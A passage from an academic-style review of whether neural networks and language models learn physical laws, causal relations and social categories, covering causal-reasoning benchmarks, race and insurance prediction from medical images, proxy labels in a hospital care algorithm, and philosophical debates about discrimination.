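Fine-tuning can also make a network seem to have already learned more than it had. In a simulation of supernovae, where the networks forecast poorly, a linear probe on the best network's activations predicted energy with an average error of 140 per cent. Fine-tuning reduced the error to 18 per cent, presumably by teaching the network something new.

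The evidence for a hidden law of gravity is not conclusive, however. Internò and colleagues chose which layer to probe by its results on the same test orbits, which slightly inflates the 0.91. The formula they extracted is 1/r² plus a term that depends on distance and the star's mass, whereas in Newton's law the masses multiply 1/r². An activation intervention could test whether the network uses the force to forecast, for example by increasing the force along the probe's direction and checking whether the predicted orbit bends more sharply.

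The two groups may both be right, since a network can contain information about force and still fail to use it when learning a new task. Anyone who fine-tunes such a network for science would run into the failure that Vafa and colleagues found, but that failure isn't good evidence that the network lacked the information.

### Larger models and other tasks

*Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models* (Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider, 2026) reports a similar gap in systems that learn an explicit internal model to control a pendulum, a cart with a pole, or a simple arm. Some systems that learned from images earned high rewards even though their internal forecasts went wrong within a few steps. When the researchers removed the other learned parts of one system and planned with its internal model alone, its performance on the pendulum and the cart dropped sharply. These systems were mostly trained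 for one goal each, so the theorem about agents with many goals does not apply to them.

The evidence on large pretrained models is mixed. *Context parroting* (Zhang, 2025) reports that models trained on many kinds of time series often forecast physical systems by copying from earlier in the same series. A program that only copies beat the leading models at forecasting chaotic systems, turbulence and electrocardiograms. In *How Do Video Foundation Models Encode Intuitive Physics?* (Punzo, Caselli and colleagues, 2026), probes could recover information about everyday physics from several pretrained video models, though their success depended heavily on the test and the type of probe.

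Vafa and colleagues also tested the language models o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each received 450 positions from an orbit and the strength of the force at ten of them, without being told that the numbers were forces. Most of their predictions for the other positions were poor, and symbolic regression did not recover Newton's law. The test covered only five solar systems, and all three models are now more than a year old.

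A newer benchmark, *DiscoverPhysics* (2026), has language models infer the laws of simulated worlds and state them in both code and words. In one published example, a model concluded that gravity in a two-dimensional world weakens as 1/r rather than the familiar 1/r². It supported this with a standard result from mathematical physics. A language model could have read that result in its training text, unlike a network trained only on orbits.

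## Causal knowledge learned from text

Zečević, Willig and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Parrots*, explain that text can state causal claims that ordinary observational data do not. In their example, an encyclopedia article states that altitude affects temperature. A researcher who has only a table of temperatures at different altitudes needs further assumptions to draw that conclusion, for instance about the noise in the measurements. A language model trained on the article only has to learn to repeat the claim.

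Text also includes reports of experiments, as Lampinen and colleagues pointed out. Suppose a medical journal reports that the invented hospital chose 100 asthmatics by lottery to send home, and that 30 of them died. Readers could tell from this article whether the hospital is in world A or world B, which they could not tell from its routine records. A model trained to predict the article's words can therefore learn the answer to a causal question as an association between words.

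Text also contains false causal claims, and correctly predicting the words of a false claim lowers the loss just as much as predicting those of a true one. A model that learns causal facts this way will therefore also learn some errors.

### The causal parrots argument

Zečević and colleagues conclude that language models are not causal, so the models' correct answers to causal questions need another explanation. They start from the causal hierarchy theorem, which implies that observational data alone cannot settle causal questions, however large the data set or the model. They add that language models learn from text rather than physical measurements, and lack the explicit structural equations of the neural causal models that Xia and colleagues studied.

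They find one in what they call a "loop hole" in the theorem, which is that causal assumptions can themselves be part of the data. Countries that eat more chocolate per person have more Nobel laureates, probably because wealth increases both. In a simplified version, half of all countries are rich. A rich country has a one-in-two chance of eating a lot of chocolate (X = 1) and, independently, a one-in-two chance of having many laureates (Y = 1). Poor countries have neither. This gives

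P(Y = 1 | X = 1) = 1/2 and P(Y = 1 | do(X = 1)) = 1/4

because eating a lot of chocolate is a sign that a country is rich but doesn't make it rich. Now imagine a second structural causal model with a single variable, W, whose value is the causal diagram of the first. The diagram has arrows from wealth to chocolate and from wealth to laureates, but none from chocolate to laureates. Anyone who observes W can tell that making people eat more chocolate would leave the share of countries with many laureates at 1/4. Zečević and colleagues call the second model a "meta" structural causal model, because its observational data can answer questions about interventions in the first. They suggest that a process of this kind puts causal facts into encyclopedias and other training text.

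The argument so far shows how a language model could answer causal questions by repeating its training text. Zečević and colleagues conjecture that whenever a model answers a causal question correctly, it does so only because the answer was in its training data and repeating it minimises the training error. To prove this, someone would have to identify the process that put the causal facts into the text, show that repeating those facts gives the lowest training error, and show that models do repeat them. Zečević and colleagues consider the first two tasks infeasible or at least extremely difficult, so they tested only whether models give the right answers.

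One of their results fits the conjecture poorly. They described short causal chains to the models and asked whether one thing in a chain caused another. On six questions about invented things such as "quab" and "blaong", GPT-3 got none right and GPT-4 got all six. Nobody has written about what quabs cause, so GPT-4 can't have repeated a fact about them. It may have learned from text a general rule about how causes form chains. If such a rule counts as a causal fact in the training data, the result is consistent with the conjecture, but the conjecture no longer distinguishes repeating from reasoning.

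The theorem is also not enough to support the conclusion that language models are not causal. It concerns what can be learned from observing a system, and text that reports experiments on the system contains information that observation alone does not provide.

### Recall, calculation and discovery

Causal questions can test at least three abilities, and a model may have one without the others.

| Ability | Sample question | Where the answer comes from |
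|---|---|---|
| Recall | Does altitude affect temperature? | A fact in the training text |
| Calculation | Severity affects who gets a drug and who recovers. A quarter of cases are severe. With the drug, 40% of severe and 80% of mild cases recover; without it, 20% and 70% do. Would giving everyone the drug raise the recovery rate? | The causal graph and numbers in the question |
| Discovery | A and B are independent, but each correlates with C. Does A cause C? | Working out which causal graphs fit the data |

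The calculation weights each group's recovery rate by its share of patients. With the drug, 70 per cent recover (0.25 × 0.4 + 0.75 × 0.8), and without it 57.5 per cent do, so the answer is yes.

The answer to the discovery question is also yes if there are no hidden common causes and no effects that exactly cancel out, because only the graph A → C ← B then fits. Suppose instead that A and B are correlated but become independent once we know C. Then A → C → B, A ← C ← B and A ← C → B all fit, so we can't tell from the data whether A causes C.

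A test that seems to measure causal discovery may measure only recall. One well-known data set contains measurements of 108 pairs of variables, such as altitude and temperature, which statistical methods use to try to work out which variable in each pair is the cause. Language models scored well on it in 2023, but they received only the variables' names. Zečević and colleagues point out that these scores do not show causal inference, and that the data set's compilers don't guarantee its answers.

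### CLadder and Corr2Cause

Jin (2024), in *Causality for Natural Language Processing*, describes two benchmarks designed to test causal reasoning without factual knowledge. One of them, CLadder, has about 10,000 calculation questions covering all three of Pearl's levels. Some questions contradict common sense and others use random variables. *CRAwDAD* (2025) explains that this was meant to force models to reason rather than remember. Guessing scores about 50 per cent. *Epistemic Regret Minimization* (2026) gives the original results as 52.2 per cent for GPT-3.5 and 62.0 per cent for GPT-4.

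Current reasoning models, which work through intermediate steps before answering, regularly score above 90 per cent. Clarke, Karn and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs*, doubt that this shows causal reasoning. The program that writes the questions leaves shortcuts in them, features that predict the answer but are unrelated to the ability being tested. Many questions about average effects can be answered by comparing the first two probabilities and checking whether the question asks about an increase or a decrease. Clarke and colleagues trained a random forest, a classifier made of many decision trees, on surface features of the questions, and it got 87 per cent right.

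When Clarke and colleagues deleted the causal graph and background from each question, the accuracy of five leading models fell by only 0.6 to 4.2 percentage points. When they removed probabilities needed for the calculation, the models still scored 11 to 21 points above chance. On one question, deleting "hard" from "hard-working" reduced GPT-5.2's accuracy over 100 runs from 100 per cent to about zero.

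These results are stronger evidence that CLadder is a flawed test than they are of how models answer it. A model that uses the graph when given one could still guess well without it if the first two probabilities are usually enough. The above-chance scores on unanswerable questions are harder to explain by causal reasoning, but they fit Clarke and colleagues' suspicion that the models' training data included copies of CLadder.

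The leading models tested on CounterBench, a similar benchmark of counterfactual questions, scored between 48.6 and 52.2 per cent, no better than guessing. But the random forest scored 79.1 per cent, so CounterBench seems to have shortcuts too, and a high score on it would also be weak evidence of causal knowledge.

Corr2Cause has more than 200,000 causal discovery questions, and the 17 language models in the original study did little better than chance. Researchers usually report F1, a score out of 100 that combines the share of a model's "yes" answers that are right with the share of true cases it finds. Random guessing scored 20 and GPT-4 scored 29. Training on the benchmark raised one smaller model's score to 95, but it fell to 55 when researchers paraphrased the questions.

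Later models did better. In *Causal Reasoning in Pieces*, Kadziolka and Salehkaleybar (2025) tested two early reasoning models, and DeepSeek-R1 scored 65 and o3-mini 66. They then split the task into four prompts. The model first finds which variables are directly linked, then looks for arrows that meet, as in A → C ← B. Next it works out the direction of as many other arrows as it can, and finally it checks whether the claim holds in every graph that is still possible. The scores rose to 80 and 84. Because the prompts follow a standard statistical algorithm, the improvement shows that the models could carry out the method, but not that they would have thought of it.

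Roy and Parbhoo (2026), in *Why LLMs Fail at Causal Discovery and How Interventional Agents Escape*, argue that some training methods do have a fundamental limit. They prove that

score(right answer) − score(wrong answer) ≤ Bκ√(2δ)

where δ measures how differently the network represents the two answers, κ limits the size of its features, and B limits the weights on them. Large causal graphs can have nearly identical descriptions, so δ approaches zero and the network can't separate them. The theorem assumes that training hardly changes the network's features. Training that does change them falls outside it.

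Roy and Parbhoo propose asking a language model many small questions, such as whether one variable would change after an intervention on another, then using a separate program to find the causal graph that fits the answers. But nobody carries out the interventions, and the guarantee that the method finds the right graph assumes that the model answers correctly more often than not. If the stated correlations fit both A → C → B and A ← C → B, the question doesn't contain enough information to determine whether changing A would change B. The method did better than fine-tuned models on a new set of 18,000 larger problems, but a program that always answered "no" would have scored perfectly, because "no" was the correct answer to every problem.

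### Reading, analysing and experimenting

In *METER*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) test whether models can reason about causes described in a passage. Each of 4,145 passages comes with three multiple-choice questions: one about a cause, one about the effect of a new action, and one about what would have happened otherwise. To make recall less useful, they kept only causes and effects that several language models did not recognise as connected without the passage.

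GPT-5 correctly answered 93 per cent of the questions about causes, 82 per cent of those about new actions and 72 per cent of those about counterfactuals. Gemini 3 Pro scored within a point of GPT-5 on each type, and people scored 96, 93 and 91 per cent. The questions about causes are often close to reading comprehension, because the passage may state the cause. On the harder questions, models often chose answers with unsupported details, such as a claim that a heart procedure would halve mortality. Both models are more than a year old, so the gap between them and people may have narrowed.

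Newer models do well at causal data analysis. *CausalDS* (Leban, Saarinen and Sun, 2026) gives agents a story, a table of simulated data and tools for writing code. In one story, a subsidy influences whether farmers irrigate, and soil permeability affects both irrigation and erosion, but nobody has measured the permeability. Agents have to decline questions they can't answer from the data. GPT-6 Astra passed 96.1 per cent of the tasks with right-or-wrong scoring, compared with 81.4 per cent for Claude Opus 4.8, 81.0 per cent for GPT-5.5 and 78.7 per cent for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Claude Fable 5.1 passed 68.6 per cent, but its provider's safety filters blocked some tasks. Because the stories describe the causal structure, the benchmark mainly tests calculation and judgment about what the data can show.

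*ACED* (Chen, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) tests agents that choose their own experiments. In the repair tasks, the output of a simulated greenhouse, data centre or other system has dropped, and the agent has 15 experiments to find out which of about 25 controls to change. The designers assigned the controls' causal roles at random, so facts recalled from text are an unreliable guide. A repair counts only if it achieves at least 90 per cent of the best possible improvement and the agent gives a mostly correct account of the causes. In a separate set of tasks, the agent must answer a specified question, such as what all the causes of one variable are, or which treatment helps without harming a protected group.

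| Model | Repairs accepted | Correct on specified questions (best set-up) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 43% | 77% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 32% | 77% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 17% | 94% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 13% | 91% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2% | 90% |

The models that did best on specified questions did not do best on repairs. GPT-6 Astra tested a relevant control on its own in 94 per cent of repair tasks but tried a working fix in only half of them, often because its attempts lacked the right dose or a second control. No model fixed more than 6 per cent of the systems with two independent causes.

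Some of these failures came from missing information rather than poor causal reasoning. Agents normally saw only their latest result and their own notes. When Chen and colleagues gave GPT-6 Astra the full history, its accepted repairs rose from 41 per cent in one run to 56 per cent. Tasks could also be solved without sophisticated causal reasoning, because the experiments supplied much of the causal knowledge. A simple script that ranked the controls by their correlation with the output and then tested them found a working fix in 51 per cent of tasks, compared with 53 per cent for GPT-6 Astra.

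Models also don't always apply the causal knowledge they have. Okumura (2026), in *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution*, gave four models correlations between companies' use of AI and their results, without enough evidence to infer a cause. The models were GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. They withheld a causal conclusion in 92 to 100 per cent of responses to academic questions, but in only 7 to 18 per cent when the user wanted practical advice. After a one-sentence request to reconsider the causal relationships, the rate rose to between 71 and 100 per cent.

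### Causal relations in the activations

A model's network may also contain causal information that the model does not use when it answers. In *Causal Tongue-Tie*, Ding and Zhang (2026) trained linear probes on eight open models, using CLadder questions that agree with common sense. They tested the probes on 80 questions that contradict it, for example by describing a world where smoking prevents lung cancer. The probes found the answer that the question's evidence supported at least 96.9 per cent of the time, while the models' own yes-or-no answers were right only 35 to 53 per cent of the time.

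To test whether one of the models uses this information, Ding and Zhang removed the corresponding direction from its activations. The model's output normally changes when a question swaps cause and effect, and removing the direction reduced this change by 96 per cent. Removing a random direction made almost no difference. But pushing the activations along the original direction did not reliably change the model's answers. Copying in the whole activation vector from a matching common-sense question corrected 57 per cent of 42 wrong answers, but they copied it near the end of the network, where the vector may simply carry a "yes" or "no".

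There is therefore stronger evidence that the model contains the information than that it uses the information to answer. It is also unclear whether the information is causal. Since surface features predict most CLadder answers, the probes may only detect which of two probabilities is larger. Running Clarke and colleagues' random forest on the same 80 questions would show how much of the probes' success these features could explain.

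*For What Reason?* (2026) examines a simpler case, the difference between "so" and "yet". In LLaMA and Mistral models, swapping activations between sentences with these words shifts the prediction between "able" and "unable". This is good evidence that the models use an internal distinction between consequence and contrast. But this distinction concerns how a sentence connects two events, and a model could make it without representing whether one event really causes the other.

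*Evidence-Type Competition* (2026) studies how observational records in a prompt can suppress a causal direction a model has learned from interventional data. In the METER study, Li and colleagues estimated how much each part of the input influenced a small Qwen model's answers. The relevant evidence had less influence on answers to questions about interventions and counterfactuals than on answers to questions about causes. Pointing out the evidence in the prompt raised scores by 2.5 to 4.6 percentage points, so the model had been underusing it.

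### Testimony

People also learn most causal facts from others. Few of those who know that smoking causes cancer have looked at the data, and Zečević and colleagues remark that people recall the effect of altitude on temperature rather than consult measurements. If a person can know a causal fact from reading it in a textbook, then learning from text doesn't by itself rule out causal knowledge in a language model.

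The reply does not show that models can do everything else people do with testimony. Someone who doubts the claim about altitude can carry a thermometer up a hill and reject it if the air gets warmer. Zečević and colleagues wrote in 2023 that language models could not process physical measurements to check what they had learned from text. That is no longer true of agents that can run experiments and analyse the results, although even the best ones often fail to find the cause in the repair tasks.

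People and models can also lack the same knowledge after learning from testimony. A language model trained on Caruana's account could repeat the pneumonia doctors' view that asthma is a serious risk. But neither the doctors nor the model could work out from that account how many asthmatics would die at home.

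## Social categories and the institutions behind labels

A language model can learn about hospitals and insurers from text that describes them. An image classifier has no such text, but it can often identify social facts about the people in its images. It may do this without any social knowledge. A machine that sorts banknotes can recognise a ten-pound note by its size and watermark without representing the central bank or the shared expectations that make the paper count as money. If the bank withdrew the note, the machine would keep accepting it because the paper would look the same.

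### Race in medical images

In *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022) trained networks to predict patients' self-reported race from X-rays and other scans. Radiologists generally believe that nobody can tell a patient's race from these images. The table gives the AUC for identifying Black patients, which is the probability that a random Black patient gets a higher score than a random other patient (0.5 is chance).

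| Images | Same source as the training data | Other sources |
|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | 0.94 to 0.99 | 0.96 to 0.98 |
| Chest CT scans | 0.96 | 0.87 to 0.90 |
| Neck X-rays | 0.92 | – |
| Mammograms | 0.81 | – |

They then looked for a simple physical explanation. Body-mass index alone gave an AUC of 0.55, and the diagnoses attached to the X-rays gave at most 0.61. Age, sex, disease and body build together gave only 0.65. The networks still did well on patients whose X-rays showed no disease (0.94), and after the researchers clipped the brightest parts of the images to hide differences in bone density (0.96). However, training on data with an equal distribution of diseases lowered the AUC to 0.75. Disease may therefore contribute something, although the drop could also come from having fewer training images.

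Damaging the images did not remove the signal either. The AUC was 0.74 to 0.80 with added noise and 0.64 to 0.72 with blurring, and it stayed above chance when the researchers shrank each X-ray to 4 × 4 pixels. In another test, they filtered out everything but fine texture. The radiologists on the team could no longer tell that some of these images were X-rays, but a network could still predict race from them.

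These tests are stronger evidence against any single explanation than against a combination of many weak clues, which Gichoya and colleagues accept could be partly responsible. In *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness*, Sutariya and Petersen (2026) describe later work that found two such clues. A network can identify race from the number of pixels at each grey level in an X-ray, with no information about shapes, and technical settings such as the view of the chest also contribute a good deal to the identification.

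Gichoya and colleagues define race as a social, political and legal construct that combines how others see a person with how that person identifies, and an X-ray records neither. A high AUC therefore shows that something in patients' bodies, or in the way hospitals X-ray them, correlates with the answers they give on a form. If a country changed the options on its forms, some labels would change even though the X-rays stayed the same, and nothing in the network would help anyone predict the new labels.

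### Weaker results from heart scans

Duffy, Clarke and colleagues tried the same thing with echocardiograms (ultrasound videos of the heart) in *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* (2022). They trained networks on 99,909 videos from Stanford and tested them there and at Cedars-Sinai, a hospital in Los Angeles.

| Prediction | Stanford | Cedars-Sinai |
|---|---|---|
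| Sex (AUC) | 0.93 | 0.85 |
| Age (average error) | 7.4 years | 9.3 years |
| Black or not (AUC) | 0.74 | 0.71 |
| Asian or not (AUC) | 0.73 | 0.66 |
| White or not (AUC) | 0.71 | 0.63 |

Duffy and colleagues conclude that the predictions of age and sex carried over to the second hospital but those of race did not. The figures only partly support this, because the AUC for sex fell by as much as any of the AUCs for race. The clearer difference is that race was hard to predict even at Cedars-Sinai, where training on the same view of the heart gave an AUC of 0.84 for sex but only 0.54 to 0.60 for race.

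The researchers suspected that the networks were predicting race from other differences between the groups. To test this, they built data sets in which race overlapped with sex, or with age, to different degrees. At one extreme, all White patients were male and all other patients were female, so a network could predict race correctly by detecting sex. Across these data sets, the AUC for race ranged from 0.53 to 0.85. Changing the racial mix had little effect on predictions of age or sex.

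Real hospital data contain many overlaps of this kind. At Cedars-Sinai, chronic kidney disease appeared in 41 per cent of the records of Black patients and 25 per cent of those of White patients. A simple model given only a list of each patient's illnesses distinguished White patients from others with an AUC of 0.62, about as well as the networks did from video. Duffy and colleagues attribute such differences in disease partly to racism in medicine and society. If so, a network that detects the effects of kidney disease on the heart may have found a consequence of how people treat a racial group without representing that treatment.

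It is unclear how much of this applies to X-rays. Gichoya and colleagues scored only 0.65 when they used the known differences between groups, far below their networks' scores, and Duffy and colleagues say they can't extend their findings to other kinds of image.

### Do diagnostic networks use race?

A network trained to predict race will use any feature that helps it do so. The more important concern is that a network meant for diagnosis might learn to use race as a shortcut.

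In *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models*, Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2023) examined whether a probe's success at predicting race shows that a diagnostic network has learned to detect it. On one large set of X-rays, probes reached AUCs of 0.78 to 0.80 on diagnostic networks, 0.77 to 0.79 on a network trained only on everyday photographs, and 0.67 to 0.75 on a network with random weights. The last two networks could not have learned anything about race from X-rays, so the probe's success on the diagnostic networks is no evidence that they learned to detect race through diagnostic training.

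Even if a network does encode race, it might not use that encoding in its diagnosis. Suppose it computes two features, x₁ and x₂, and that disease depends on x₁ + x₂ while race depends on x₁ − x₂. A probe could predict race perfectly from the features that the network uses for diagnosis, yet knowing x₁ − x₂ would give no information about x₁ + x₂.

Glocker and colleagues also found that, with the same cut-off for everybody, the network wrongly reported "no finding" for 23 per cent of Black patients with an abnormality, compared with 20 per cent of such White patients. When the researchers resampled the test data so that the racial groups had similar ages and rates of disease, both figures were 20 per cent, so the difference had come from the mix of patients. But a gap remained for fluid around the lungs, which the network detected in 72 per cent of affected Black patients and 78 per cent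 of affected White patients.

Researchers found no strong evidence that the diagnostic networks they examined used race, though statistical tests showed some association between race and the outputs. A network can also have different error rates across racial groups without using race. *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models*, a 2026 analysis of 117 models, attributes such differences to the use of the same decision threshold for every group. A network can rank patients about equally well within each group and still make different errors in each when a single threshold is applied.

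Networks do take this kind of shortcut when the training data reward it strongly enough. For *Deep Learning Applied to Chest X-Rays*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2020) trained networks on data in which a characteristic such as sex matched the diagnosis perfectly, then tested them on patients for whom the two were unrelated. When the characteristic was sex, the AUC for heart failure was 0.66, compared with 0.81 for a network trained on balanced data. For pneumonia, in a different set of X-rays, the AUC was 0.53, close to guessing, compared with 0.78. Real data are rarely so extreme, so these results don't show how often networks take such shortcuts in practice.

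One way to reduce the risk is to remove parts of the image that diagnosis doesn't need. Sutariya and Petersen cropped X-rays to a box around the lungs. On images from a second hospital, the AUC for predicting race from a diagnostic network's activations fell from 0.62 to 0.59, while the AUC for diagnosis barely changed, from 0.742 to 0.738. On images from the training hospital, cropping didn't change how well a probe could predict race. Intervening on the direction in the activations that encodes race would test more directly whether this information affects the diagnoses.

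### Insurance type

Health insurance depends on institutions even more obviously than race does. In the United States, Medicare mainly covers people aged 65 and over, Medicaid covers people with low incomes, and many others have private insurance, often through an employer. Jabbour and colleagues found that a network could identify Medicaid patients from chest X-rays with an AUC of 0.70. They could identify these patients just as well from age alone, so the network may only have been estimating age.

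In *Algorithms Trained on Normal Chest X-rays Can Predict Health Insurance Types*, Chen, Abulibdeh and colleagues (2025) trained networks to distinguish public from private insurance. To limit the influence of age and visible disease, they excluded patients aged 65 or over and X-rays that showed disease or medical devices. Their best network achieved an AUC of 0.70 on images from a Boston hospital and 0.68 on images from Stanford. With randomly assigned labels, the AUC was 0.50, which is chance level.

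The best prediction from age, race and sex together had an AUC of 0.59. Networks trained only on White patients reached 0.70 in Boston and 0.65 at Stanford, where far fewer images were available. The signal was also spread across the image. Blanking any one of nine squares hardly affected a network's predictions, and a network given only one square still reached an AUC between 0.59 and 0.64.

Chen and colleagues suggest that poverty, stress and diet may leave faint marks on the body, and also mention differences in positioning or exposure. Their controls don't rule out some simpler explanations. They sorted patients into three broad age groups, one spanning 50 to 64, but a network can often estimate age more precisely. They also mixed two frontal views of the chest, and the type of view helps networks predict race. A fairer comparison would give the simple model each patient's exact age,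 weight and type of view.

They also did not show that insurance affects diagnosis. The 2026 analysis of 117 models compared errors between insurance groups at the same hospital. False positive rates differed significantly in 116 of the models, but in only 18 when the researchers compared patients in the same age band. Age seems to explain much of the gap, but comparing smaller groups also makes real differences harder to detect. The median difference fell only from 0.089 to 0.063, while the difference expected by chance rose from 0.020 to 0.054.

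If a state raised the income limit for Medicaid, some people would move from private to public insurance with no change in their lungs, and the network would misclassify many of them. To predict the change, it would need information about the eligibility rule, which neither the X-rays nor the labels contain.

### What makes someone a member of a category

Anyone judging whether a classifier discriminates has to decide what it means for sex or race to affect its output. Many researchers use a causal diagram that treats sex as one variable among others. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020), in *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?*, argue that this approach misunderstands what sex and race are.

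Their main example is graduate admissions at Berkeley in the 1970s. The university accepted 44 per cent of the men who applied and 35 per cent of the women, but within departments the gap disappeared, because women more often applied to departments that were hard to get into. Two invented departments reproduce these figures:

| Department | Acceptance rate | Men applying | Women applying |
|---|---|---|---|
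| Easier to enter | 60% | 600 | 375 |
| Harder to enter | 20% | 400 | 625 |
| Accepted in total | | 440 of 1,000 | 350 of 1,000 |

In Pearl's diagram of the case, sex affects admission both directly and through the choice of department:

department = f(sex) and admission = g(sex, department)

The direct effect is the change in admission when we switch an applicant's sex and hold the department fixed. Pearl treats it as the measure of intentional discrimination, and in the invented example it is zero. The calculation relies on modularity, the assumption that we can change one equation without changing the others. It must make sense to alter how sex relates to the choice of department without changing sex itself or its direct effect on admission.

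Hu and Kohler-Hausmann think the fact that more men than women go into mathematics is part of what sex is as a social status, rather than an effect of it. They compare this with being Catholic, where a diagram might have an arrow from "Catholic" to "attends Sunday Mass". If the diagram were modular, we could replace Mass with a Saturday synagogue service for all Catholics, and "Catholic" would keep its meaning and all its other effects. But Mass, the Pope and belief in the resurrection are part of what makes Catholicism the religion it is. They constitute the category, much as two hydrogen atoms and an oxygen atom constitute a water molecule, and they exist together with it, whereas a cause comes before its effect.

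They also make a moral argument. In their example, an admissions officer rejects people with attached earlobes because a childhood bully had them. This is irrational and unkind, but it differs from sex discrimination because attached earlobes have no social meaning. If society steered people with attached earlobes away from mathematics and towards the humanities, rejecting them would become discrimination in the full sense, because of the same patterns that a causal diagram treats as separate effects of the trait. On this view, asking how Berkeley would treat women if they applied to mathematics as often as men means asking about a different society, in which being a woman would mean something else.

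The argument is convincing about changes to a whole society but less so about small ones. If a single applicant switches from history to mathematics, the social meaning of sex stays the same, and an admissions office may only want to know whether its staff treat two such applications differently. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann accept that such individual changes are possible, but reply that causal diagrams are supposed to describe general relationships, for which individuals are only evidence. They give no test for which features constitute a category and which are its effects, so two people who accept their argument could still disagree about how to classify the choice of department.

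### Causal replies

In an audit study, researchers send employers matched job applications that differ only in a sign of race or sex, such as the applicant's name. *Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction* (2025) reports that social scientists widely regard these studies as a gold standard. It also reports that American law and fairness criteria for algorithms use the same causal notion of discrimination.

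Weinberger (2023), in *Signal Manipulation and the Causal Analysis of Racial Discrimination*, defends this kind of test by arguing that the experimenter manipulates a signal of race, and so doesn't have to change anyone's race or separate race from its social setting. Whether a name counts as a signal of race depends partly on sociology and on moral views about discrimination. Once that is settled, a causal test can show whether the signal makes a difference. Weinberger considers this compatible with the view that race is a social construction.

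The reply works well for a classifier that reads job applications. Engineers can change the applicant's name, run the classifier again and compare the scores, and the result is correct whatever race consists of. The reply works less well for X-rays, because information about race seems to be spread throughout the image and there is no single feature to change.

Even with names, the interpretation is open to dispute. If the names that employers associate with Black applicants also suggest a poorer background, a researcher could treat this as a flaw in the experiment and choose other names. Someone who thinks that assumptions about class are part of what race means in America would keep them. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2024) return to this problem and report that the main view in causal research defines the effect of race as the effect of perceived race, and commonly equates it with discriminatory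 treatment. They point out that whether the two really are equivalent has high stakes for discrimination cases in court.

Causal abstraction, which researchers also use to match networks with algorithms, offers another reply. One could treat sex as a high-level variable that stands for a bundle of more detailed facts, and define an intervention on sex as a change to the whole bundle. The modeller then has to say what the bundle contains. If it excludes the choice of department, sex has no effect on admission in the invented example. If it includes that choice, switching from "female" to "male" raises the chance of admission from 35 to 44 per cent. Both calculations are valid, and no one can tell from the records which one measures discrimination.

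### When cost stands in for need

Social institutions also affect what labels measure. American hospitals used an algorithm to choose patients for extra care. In 2019, Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues showed that it gave Black patients lower risk scores than equally sick White patients. Smart and Kasirzadeh (2024) use this case in *Beyond Model Interpretability* to argue that explaining a model can require explaining the society around it.

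The hospitals wanted to know who needed care, but the algorithm predicted how much each patient's care would cost. Cost was a proxy label, a recorded quantity used in place of the one the hospitals wanted to know. It was a poor proxy because hospitals and doctors spent about $1,800 a year less on Black patients than on White patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Black patients were considerably sicker than White patients with the same score, with more signs of uncontrolled illness.

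The choice of label can change who gets help, as an invented programme with 200 places shows. Suppose that care for a White patient costs $3,000 a year for each chronic condition, and that care for a Black patient with the same conditions costs $1,800 less in total. Predictions of cost are perfect, and the programme fills its places from the top of the ranking, drawing lots to break ties.

| Patients | Conditions | Cost | Number | Chosen by cost | Chosen by conditions |
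|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 5 | $15,000 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Black | 5 | $13,200 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| White | 4 | $12,000 | 100 | 100 | about 50 |
| Black | 4 | $10,200 | 100 | 0 | about 50 |

Black patients get 50 of the 200 places when the programme ranks people by cost and about 100 when it ranks them by number of conditions. Under the cost ranking, a White patient needs four conditions to get a place and a Black patient needs five. At a predicted cost of $12,000, White patients have 4 conditions and Black patients have an average of 4.6.

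The algorithm would not need race as an input to produce this result. If its inputs include last year's spending, they already reflect the lower spending on Black patients. An ordinary test would not reveal a problem either, since the labels in the test data are also costs.

Examining the inside of such a model would not reveal the fault either. It might show that past spending strongly influences the score, as expected in a good predictor of cost. As with the asthma records, the same data would produce the same model if Black patients cost less because they needed less care, and its scores would then be a fair guide to need. Obermeyer and colleagues found the fault by comparing the scores with separate measures of health.

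The algorithm only predicted costs. The people who designed and used it treated its predictions as measures of need, although Smart and Kasirzadeh write that the algorithm itself interprets lower costs as lower needs. The distinction matters for the remedy because changing the label could reduce the bias, which would have remained even if the model had predicted costs more accurately.

A better label can still be a proxy. A count of chronic conditions includes only diagnosed conditions, so people who rarely see a doctor may appear healthier than they are. Glocker and colleagues make a similar point about X-rays. If doctors systematically misdiagnose one group, the errors enter both the training and test labels, and resampling can't remove them. Labels for toxic language have the same weakness if annotators mistake a dialect for abuse.

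### Explaining the institution

Smart and Kasirzadeh call their proposal "socio-structural" explanation. They borrow an example from the philosopher Alan Garfinkel, in which a teacher decides in advance to give a class of 50 one A, 24 Bs and 25 Cs. Mary gets the A. Saying that she "wrote an original and thoughtful final" doesn't fully explain her grade, because several students could have done so and only one could get an A. A full explanation has to mention both the teacher's rule and that her work was the best in the class.

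They then imagine a hiring model that favours men for senior jobs. A standard explanation method attributes 0.4 of one man's score to his ten years of leadership experience, and 0.2 of a woman's score to her seven years. This may be correct, but it doesn't explain why the women tend to have less experience. The model also deducts 0.1 for each year of a career break. In the example, 40 per cent of the women have had breaks, averaging 2.5 years, compared with 10 per cent of the men, whose breaks average one year. The average deduction is therefore 0.10 for women and 0.01 for men. The model applies the same rule to everyone, but the deductions differ because women do most of the childcare in society.

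An explanation at this level suggests remedies that a list of influential inputs would not. The company could limit the weight the model gives to continuous experience, add examples of successful executives with career breaks to the training data, or have a person review any candidate whose score is low mainly because of a career break.

One could object that this account explains the institution but not the model. Two networks could predict health costs by quite different computations, and the same account of American health care would fit both, as well as a clerk with a table of average costs. Someone who asks why a particular patient scored 0.7 needs to know about the computation, which the history of access to medicine does not describe.

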